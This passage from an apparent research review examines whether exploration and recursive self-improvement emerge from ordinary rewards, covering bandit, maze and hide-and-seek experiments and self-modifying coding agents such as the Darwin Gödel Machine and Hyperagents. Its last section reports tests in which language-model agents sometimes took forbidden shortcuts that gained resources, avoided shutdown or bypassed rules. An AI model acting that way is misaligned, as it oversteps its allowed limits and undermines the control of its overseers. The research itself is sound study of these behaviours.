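They adapted a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to predict how much reward each available action would bring. The agent took the action with the highest prediction, and had no bonus for exploring. It faced two kinds of task:

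- *Slot machines.* Each of three machines paid out with its own hidden probability.
- *A frozen lake.* The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t.

After each episode, the computer replaced the machines or the grid with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average. The agent's memory was the most recent part of its record, measured in tokens, the units of input a language model reads. In the table, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best choices.

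| Average episodes per task | Memory (tokens) | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | – |

On the slot machines, when tasks were long and it had plenty of memory, the agent beat two standard methods designed to explore. Thompson sampling scored 0.614, and a method that sometimes acts at random scored 0.499. On one frozen lake, the agent spent about 9 per cent of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and about 0.2 per cent from the eighth episode on. But in some trials it never found the goal, and in others it wasted time walking into walls.

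Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring tasks or memory. But their scores measure success, and an agent can explore without succeeding. When the machines changed after every episode, Thompson sampling also scored about zero, because nothing it learned remained useful. Similarly, an agent with a 32-token memory would do badly even if it tried every machine, since it would soon forget the results. The scores are good evidence that exploration stops helping when either condition is missing, but weaker evidence that the agent stops exploring.

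#### The unexpected result on long-term credit

The third condition was not necessary for the slot machines. When Rentschler and Roberts made training ignore all rewards from later episodes, the agent did about as well as before. This is surprising, because an agent that ignores later turns should never give up 0.3 to try the unknown option in the example above.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something like Thompson sampling. In that method, the agent draws a random guess at each option's reward from its beliefs, then picks the option with the highest guess. In the example, it would guess 0.8 for the unknown option a quarter of the time, and so would sometimes try it even on the last turn. A language model's predictions can vary with irrelevant details of its input, which may have a similar effect to random guesses. In repeated trials on the same machines, the agent's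 choices varied widely at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. This fits the explanation, but Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

If this explanation is right, the agent gained information from some choices that it didn't make for that purpose. Such choices seem to be a poor substitute for planning in longer tasks. On the frozen lake task, the agent's score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 when it ignored later episodes.

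Training also supplied part of the exploration. Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data in advance by choosing actions at random, so the agent never had to gather its own. It learned how to use information and saw what unfamiliar actions led to without risking any reward. Before each test, they also filled its memory with records of random play.

### When training teaches agents not to explore

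An agent that gathers its own data can still learn not to explore, even when exploring would earn it more reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) gave agents a row of slot machines in which the first always paid 0.5. The others paid 0 on average, but some paid much more than 0.5, so an agent with 100 pulls earns more by looking for the best machine. Four of five training runs with RL², a standard method that trains an agent with memory to maximise its total reward, produced agents that pulled only the first machine. When the first machine paid 0 instead, agents trained with the same method learned to explore well.

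The earlier example of the unreliable agent suggests why. Early in training, an agent that finds a good machine rarely goes back to it, so exploring earns less than pulling the safe machine. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the safe machine. It then stops finding good machines and can't learn to go back to them.

Norman and Clune found the same problem in two harder tasks. In one, agents moved blindly around a grid where each hidden item was worth between −4 and 2. Items were worth −1 on average, but a third had positive values, which averaged 1. An agent therefore had to return to its good finds in more than three later episodes to gain more, on average, than it had lost by exploring. In the other, agents explored mazes with three reward locations, each with a 30 per cent chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth −1.

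| Training method | Slot machines | Hidden items | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² (total reward) | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX (total reward plus a novelty bonus that fades) | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |

In the mazes, RL² agents spun in place and earned zero reward. HyperX added a novelty bonus, but the task reward could still train agents to avoid exploring.

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, trains two policies. One is trained to score as highly as possible. The other explores, and is trained only on how well the first does afterwards. After training, a search finds the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward. The method never rewards novelty, so the agents learn to explore entirely from the value of what they find. But people had to separate exploring from scoring, because training on total reward alone did not produce the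 exploration.

The failure of RL² was therefore a problem with training and doesn't change the value of information. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) similarly says that training on later reward can in principle produce the best way to explore, but is difficult to do. Rentschler and Roberts probably avoided the trap because their training data came from random actions, which an agent's growing caution could not affect.

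#### When rewards are rare

Ordinary training also struggles when rewards are rare, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *MetaCURE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to work out an unstated target, such as a place to reach or a speed to run at, within a few episodes. The robots received a reward only at or near the target. RL² did well at moving a point around a plane but failed on more complex tasks, and most other methods did badly on all the tasks.

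MetaCURE adds a curiosity reward based on two predictors. One sees only what the agent has experienced so far, while the other also knows which task the agent is doing:

r = error of the uninformed predictor − error of the informed predictor

If the two predictors' errors are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent earns the difference, 0.8, because it has seen something that helps to identify its task. Random noise raises both errors equally, so the agent earns about nothing from it. In one test with a noisy region, the informed predictor's average error there was 1.312, but the average curiosity reward late in training was −0.006.

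Performance fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues removed the curiosity reward. This is strong evidence that task reward can be too rare to train exploration on its own, at least with these methods. It doesn't show that an agent needs a general preference for novelty, because late in training the curiosity reward favoured information about the task. On a running task, the exploring behaviour also worked better when its reward included task reward. The designers had to identify each training task for the informed predictor in order to compute the curiosity reward.

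### When a search for the best reward selects curiosity

In these experiments, people decided whether to include a curiosity reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, instead searched for the reward that would make an agent most successful by an outside measure, which they called fitness. In animals, fitness would be reproductive success. The best reward is

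r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward, h is the agent's whole history as it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The agent never sees its fitness and learns only from r. The obvious candidate rewards exactly what fitness measures, but the search can select a different reward if it makes the agent fitter.

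In the first experiment, Singh and colleagues measured an agent's fitness by the number of times it ate. They tested about 54,000 rewards. The food was in two closed boxes in the corners of a grid, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness in that time.

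The best reward for that version still encouraged the agent to open boxes. A hungry agent normally received −0.05 a step, but only −0.01 when a box had just opened. The agent spent the half of its life without food running between the boxes and opening them, and was ready to eat when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

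The second experiment had a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, out of sight. The candidate rewards combined eating with a bonus for doing something the bird had not done recently:

r = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The best weights were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. An action the bird had not taken for ten steps therefore earned a bonus of 0.89, about six times the reward for eating.

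| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating ate the least because it planned as if what it could currently see was all it needed to know. It therefore kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and usually got stuck. An agent that could plan using a memory of which corridors it had just checked would have reason to search the others even if it were rewarded only for eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of additional rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world.

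This result supports both sides of the dispute over curiosity. The search had an ordinary objective that did not reward novelty, but it selected an agent with a large reward for variety. An AI designing a successor might likewise give it a curiosity reward purely to serve the designer's goal. However, the researchers had included a variety bonus among the options, so the search only had to set its weight. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes later work by Alet and colleagues in which an outer loop searched for curiosity bonuses and found some that worked across very different tasks.

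### New skills from competition and from a single goal

An ordinary reward can also lead to a long series of new skills if the problem keeps changing. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for exploring or using objects.

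The teams went through six strategies. At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. The hiders then built shelters from boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After a total of about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box first.

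Each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve, so neither needed a curiosity reward to keep learning. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted novelty in everything they could observe. As in the maze experiments, the researchers had to choose which kind of novelty to reward.

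Competition did not make the agents generally capable, however. Agents that had practiced hide-and-seek did slightly better than both novelty-trained agents and agents with no earlier training on three of five tests of skills such as counting objects and building to a plan. Baker and colleagues also thought the game was unlikely to produce a seventh strategy without changes to the environment.

#### Exploring towards one goal

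Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained a simulated robot arm without even a reward. They showed it one example of the result they wanted, such as a block in a particular bin, and had it try to reach that result in every episode. The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block and then to pick it up, before it had succeeded once. It first succeeded at the block task after about 9,300 attempts on average, while random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts. Once the arm could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

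Having the goal was not enough by itself. Other learning methods rarely succeeded with the same single goal, even when they received a reward that rose as they made progress. Liu and colleagues could not explain why theirs worked. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, traced it to how the method represents situations. The agent learns a list of numbers, ψ(s), for each situation s, and behaves as if it had the internal reward

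r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

which measures how similar s looks to the goal, g. At first, everything looks similar to the goal. As the agent visits places without finding it, training makes those places look less similar. Suppose two rooms both start at 0.9. If several fruitless visits lower the first room to 0.2, the agent will head for the second. Once it finds the goal, places along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps to that route.

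Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers for one patch of a maze to match the goal's. The agent often made a detour through the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they replaced the lists of numbers with a separate similarity score for each situation, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to solve a puzzle, which suggests that the goal gave it a direction but how efficiently it explored depended on how it learned.

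Later work extended the approach to much longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build towers of up to eight cubes without any external reward. The agent learned by setting itself more intermediate steps for harder goals. Agents trained with two established curiosity methods never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity, but the result shows that an agent can solve a very hard exploration problem without a reward for novelty.

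### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (2021) makes the most general case for ordinary rewards. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. On this view, curiosity would also develop because it helps maximise reward.

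Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives, and that agents which maximise such a number could be dangerous. This objection concerns what the reward measures, so an agent with several rewards might still explore only because exploring helps it earn them.

A more direct difficulty, shown by the slot machines and the bird, is that a reward can rank behaviours correctly without helping an agent find the best one. Exploring earned the highest total reward on Norman and Clune's slot machines, but training on that total usually led away from exploring. Rewarding the bird only for eating, which was the right measure of its success, produced a bird that hardly ate. *Reward is enough* does not claim that every learning method will succeed, so these failures don't refute it. They do limit its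 use as a prediction, because if a system fails to explore, the paper's supporters can always say that the learning method was too weak or the environment too simple.

Exploration can therefore arise from ordinary rewards, depending on the learning method and the training tasks. These experiments support the view that curiosity is a product of ordinary goals more than they support the claim that a task reward always suffices. They also count against the claim that agents must value novelty for its own sake.

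### From trying options to upgrading oneself

Upgrading, like trying an unfamiliar slot machine, can mean giving up some reward now for an uncertain benefit later, so an agent might learn to do both in the same way. In Rentschler and Roberts's slot-machine experiments, an agent with a 32-token memory scored −0.052, while one with a 256-token memory scored 0.792. A possible test would let the agent with the smaller memory obtain the larger one by giving up the first ten episodes of a 30-episode task. It would probably earn much more reward overall by accepting. If many tasks included this offer, and training credited the upgrade with the rewards that followed, the agent could learn to accept it without any curiosity reward.

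The agent might also learn to refuse the upgrade. Early in training, it would not yet know how to use a larger memory, so the upgrade would use up ten episodes and bring little benefit. As with the safe slot machine, training could then teach the agent to avoid upgrades before it had learned what they were good for. Developers could prevent this by training it to use the larger memory first, but they would then be supplying part of the motive to upgrade.

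Learning to explore is harder when the changes to be tried are rare and drastic. An agent can learn that trying unfamiliar slot machines tends to raise its reward because it meets thousands of them, but it may have only one chance to redesign its own method of learning. Experience with small upgrades might carry over, but training on hide-and-seek helped only slightly on other tests, which suggests that such transfer is not automatic. Unlike trying a slot machine, a redesign could also change how the agent uses whatever it discovers next.

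None of the agents in these experiments had such a choice. The hiders learned to build shelters, which nobody had specified, but people had fixed the actions available to them and the procedure that trained them.

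## Self-improving programs tested with parts removed

Several research groups have built programs that rewrite their own code, test the result and repeat. Some have also run ablations, removing the archive or preventing changes to the part that makes the improvements. These experiments bear more directly on recursive self-improvement than experiments with mazes and slot machines do, because the program being changed also makes the next change.

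### An early attempt

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that followed rules of thumb about which mathematical ideas were interesting enough to develop. Its successor, Eurisko, stored such rules as code that it could write, alter and test, so it could change how it searched. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that led nowhere. Rules that favoured interesting ideas were not enough without a reliable way to tell which changes had helped. Recent systems mostly test changes on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

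### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes, where the original Gödel machine had to prove that they would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some Python code that gave the model its instructions and two tools. One tool ran commands. The other edited files, but only by overwriting the whole file. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the system could rewrite only the code around it. Each cycle went as follows:

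1. *Choose a parent.* A selection rule picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. *Read its failures.* A second language model, o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the hidden tests for that task.
3. *Propose a change.* o1 describes one general improvement, such as a tool that can edit part of a file, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
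4. *Edit the code.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. *Test.* The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
6. *Store.* The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The selection rule gives each agent a weight, and an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to it:

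w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has nine offspring gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to build on it.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it measures how rarely the search has built on an agent, not how unusual the agent is. A new agent that behaved exactly like its parent would get the full bonus. The novelty search in the maze experiments instead compared what the robots did.

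After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system had given itself a tool for editing selected parts of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

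Part of this gain came from repairing a deliberately crude starting agent. Because o1 saw the hidden tests, it could also have passed on answers to particular tasks. The researchers checked the agents' code and found no sign of this. The improvements also carried over to new conditions, which memorised answers would not have done. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. When the researchers replaced that agent's language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0 per cent.

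### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The table shows scores on the smaller task sets used for comparison, so the full system's Polyglot score is 38.0 here.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
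| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. But removing the archive also removed any way to undo a mistake, so if an edit made the agent worse, every later agent inherited the damage. The result is therefore weaker support for the exploration view than it appears, because a programmer who cared only about the score would also keep a backup of the best version.

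The version that always builds on the best scorer is a fairer test of whether pursuing the score is enough. It made about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The full system scored 27 points higher on SWE-bench than the version with no archive. Being able to return to the best agent accounted for about 17 of those points, and being able to build on weaker agents for about 10. The convergence view predicts that keeping only the best variant will work about as well as keeping them all. In this experiment, keeping only the best worked well but produced a smaller gain than keeping them all.

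The ancestry of the winning SWE-bench agent suggests how weaker agents can help. The agents added to this lineage at cycles 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants beat every earlier agent. A search that always built on the best scorer would have passed over both, although it might have found another route. A small drop could also be due to chance, because the typical sampling error on 60 tasks is about six percentage points.

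The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the version with no archive or the one in which the starting agent made every change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a change as an improvement only if the new agent beats the old one under comparable conditions, and a similar standard would be useful for comparing search methods. The cheaper versions might have narrowed the gap with twice the money, though Zhang and colleagues found that these versions' progress had stalled or slowed sharply. Luck is a less likely explanation for the full system's lead on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

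The version in the last row of the table lacked recursion rather than exploration. The starting agent made every change, so the agents still got better at programming, but their improvement did not help with the next change. This version finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench, and only 32.5 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. Agents that were better at programming seem to have been better at modifying themselves without breaking something, as one would expect, since self-modification is a programming task.

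### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions that o1 follows to diagnose failures never change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with an improver, which can rewrite any of the code, including its own.

The cycle begins in the same way, by selecting a parent under a rule that favours high scores and few working offspring. The parent's improver receives the location of its code, the results of earlier tests, the number of cycles left and an instruction to modify the code. It selects the changes itself. The system tests the new hyperagent and adds it to the archive.

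Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

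| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| The improver cannot change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, not because its language model was unable to judge papers. An agent that fixed the format and then guessed would score about 0.5 if the conferences had accepted half of the papers. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs scored zero, probably because they never fixed the format. At least one run without an archive did fix it, since the interval reaches 0.560. This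 part of the experiment is therefore better evidence about overcoming an early obstacle than about learning to judge papers well.

The robot task is a better comparison, because the starting agent sometimes succeeded at it. The full system's median was about three times that of the version with no archive. But the obvious solution, a simple reward for height, scores 0.348, and the full system beat it only slightly. The two tasks also affected each other during the search, because an agent that got none of its first few paper reviews right received no further testing on either task. A version stuck on the format problem would therefore have had little feedback on the robot task.

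The full system's lead over both reduced versions was statistically significant on both tasks, but its lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not. In that comparison, letting the system edit its own improvement procedure saved people the work of adapting the procedure to each task, but did not clearly produce better agents.

#### Whether the improver itself got better

To test the improver directly, Zhang and colleagues also took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They kept the improvers fixed and let each one work on the task agent for 50 cycles.

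| What they transferred from the earlier runs | Gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement in a modest sense, because the earlier cycles had made the improver better at making improvements, even on an unfamiliar task. The strictest definitions also require such gains to continue from one system to the next, which a single transfer cannot show.

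The original task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format again. Starting with hyperagents transferred from earlier runs sped up early progress but did not clearly improve the final result. When Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system for 200 cycles, with its improver free to change, it reached 0.610 from the original hyperagent and 0.640 from the transferred ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

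During the earlier runs, the improvers had started using sensible search methods that nobody had specified. They had written code to track the scores of successive versions and had begun to store notes for later cycles. In one note, an improver wrote that one version judged papers too harshly and another was better balanced, and suggested combining the two.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks and the language models stayed the same throughout, and in the main experiments the hyperagents could not change how the system chose parents or tested offspring.

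### Always building on the best scorer

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, took a simpler approach. Their system also keeps its earlier versions, but it always builds on the best one so far. It instructs that version to look through the records, identify an improvement and make it. Each version's rating depends half on its benchmark scores and half on speed and cost.

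Over 15 rounds, the system's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent. The rate fell from 44 to 27 per cent at round 13, but the search went back to a better version and reached the peak in the next round. Some of the early gain came from faster editing, which mattered because the agent had only five minutes for each task.

This result counts against the claim that self-improvement requires an open-ended search, at least for the first large gains. But Robeyns and colleagues describe a problem that the exploration view would predict. They found it hard to get the agent to think of new and workable ideas, and its early ideas often led to variations on the same theme. If it fixated early on a poor idea, such as ways to store open files, its later suggestions tended to be worse.

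The method also helped little on mathematics and science questions that the underlying language model already answered well. The agent often passed the question to a specialised reasoning model, and some of the aids it added may have interrupted that model's reasoning. A more exploratory search might not have helped much, because the system could change only the code around the models.

### Whether the best scorer is the best ancestor

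A search that builds on the highest-scoring agent relies on the assumption that good programmers produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running three systems and correlating the measure each system used to choose parents with the best score each agent's descendants achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 would mean it had no predictive value.

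An agent's own score on SWE-bench only weakly predicted what its descendants would achieve, with a correlation of 0.444 for the system built by Robeyns and colleagues and 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures warrant some caution, because an agent that the search builds on more often has more chances to produce one excellent descendant.

Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its whole family:

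family score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests taken by the agent and its descendants

Suppose agent A passes five of ten tests, and its two offspring pass four of ten each. Agent B passes four of ten, but its two offspring pass six each. A is the better programmer, but its family's combined score is 13/30, or 43 per cent, while B's is 16/30, or 53 per cent, so the search will usually build on B. The family score had a correlation of 0.778 with descendants' success, excluding the tests that would have made the comparison circular. These correlations gave more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counted equally, the family score's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406 for the two other measures.

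All three systems then started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| System | What it prefers to build on | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Robeyns and colleagues | The best scorer | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Good scorers with few offspring | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Agents from successful families | 56.7% | 30.5% |

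The ranking fits the idea that looking beyond the current score helps, but the differences are small. On SWE-bench, the three final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 tasks. The system that always built on the best scorer stopped improving after 360 tests because its requests became too long for the language model, yet it finished only two tasks behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference in efficiency was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours of processor time for its SWE-bench run and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231.

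The Huxley-Gödel Machine explores without a novelty bonus. It chooses agents by Thompson sampling, the method of random guesses described earlier, so it sometimes tries an agent because little is known about it yet. For example, an agent whose family has passed two tests out of three may be much better or worse than it looks. The system's only objective is the final agent's benchmark score, and it explores to raise that score. This supports the view that exploration can follow from an ordinary goal, although here people built the exploration into the search.

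### Other uses of an archive

Systems from 2026 suggest that an archive can be useful for what it records as well as the variants it preserves. In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, each change starts from one failure by one agent. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the family tree.

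Suppose a task requires five abilities and an agent fails because one of them is faulty. With no other information, the agent has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one to repair. If it also failed a second task that requires only two of those abilities, and the same fault caused both failures, its chance rises to one in two. A related agent's success at the first task could narrow the search in a similar way.

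With equal numbers of tests and changes, the new system raised an agent's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9. The new system reached 79.7 per cent without the comparison across tasks and 74.6 without the comparison across branches. The last figure is odd, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine makes neither comparison and scored higher. Differences of a few points are probably noise, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs. The full system's lead of at least 13.5 points over the others is harder to put down to chance.

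The improvements also helped on two other programming benchmarks. On the harder one, SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent solved 16.7 per cent of tasks, the new system's agent solved 26.7 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved only 13.3 per cent. Here the system used the archive to identify what was wrong with an agent, which is useful whether or not it builds new agents from the older ones.

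Removing past records lowered scores less in *SelfSearch* (2026), in which each revised agent makes the next round of changes. When agents had no access to earlier records, their average score on SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of SWE-bench, fell by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. When the initial agent made every change, the average score fell by 1.7 and 2.9 points, compared with 11 points in the corresponding test of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

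*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further, using neither an archive of earlier agents nor task scores for choosing between new ones. Its system, ELITE, tries several modifications of the same parent, studies how each works and combines what it learns into the next agent. The paper reports substantial improvement from this single line of descent, though performance can rise or fall between versions. It also suggests that an archive could preserve alternative routes.

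ELITE is a counterexample to the claim that self-improvement always needs an archive. It still explores, trying several changes before settling on the next agent, but it picks out what is useful by reasoning about the code. These later results fit the prediction that an archive matters less as the agent proposing changes gets better at exploring, but they don't confirm it, because the systems differ in their starting agents, language models and methods. A direct test would run the same ablation with increasingly capable models.

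### Who explores, and who decides to improve

People wrote the selection rule that sends the Darwin Gödel Machine back to neglected agents, so, as in the maze experiments, this preference is in the outer loop and not in any agent. Later systems have borrowed such rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) bases its rule on the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*. A system in *who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) judges agents by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, and uses an evaluator that the search cannot change.

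The ablations are therefore evidence about the third meaning of "requires curiosity", a search that preserves novelty. In these experiments, an agent counts as novel mostly because the search has seldom selected it. No experiment compared agents that valued discovery for its own sake with agents that did not.

New ideas still have to come from the agents or the models that advise them, and the repetitive suggestions that Robeyns and colleagues describe are a failure to generate such ideas. A model that favors novelty might produce better ideas, but so might one with more knowledge of software or one that keeps better notes, as the hyperagents did.

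People also supplied the motive for self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine instructs o1 to "identify ONE detailed plan that would improve the agent's coding ability". The hyperagents and the agents built by Robeyns and colleagues were also told to make improvements, and in all of these systems the loop began another round whether or not an agent had any reason to want one. The results are therefore evidence about success at self-improvement but don't show whether an agent would have a motive to attempt it.

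The hyperagents' notes and score-tracking come closest to evidence about motive. The improvers created them without being asked, because they helped with the assigned job. This is the kind of instrumental behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but the assigned job was already self-improvement. An agent told only to review papers might never have opened its own code. Zhang and colleagues have also run preliminary experiments in which hyperagents can change the rule for choosing parents. This gives the agents some control over how the search explores, but the instruction to improve still comes from people.

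## Tests of what language-model agents do, with a task and without one

The self-improving programs all began with an instruction to improve. Researchers can also give language-model agents an ordinary task, or no task, and record what they do. These tests give more direct evidence about motive, although most of them measure behaviour that only resembles self-improvement.

### When agents take a shortcut

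Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources and avoid shutdown when doing so helps with their task. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this with seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting a computing job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts gained resources or prevented a shutdown, while others only bypassed a rule. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. Software checked the state of the files and services afterwards, so the results didn't depend on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

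The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. This figure includes two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The counts in the table follow from the total and the differences the researchers report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
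| Forbidden, success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, success critical and stakes existential | 3 | 1.4% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |

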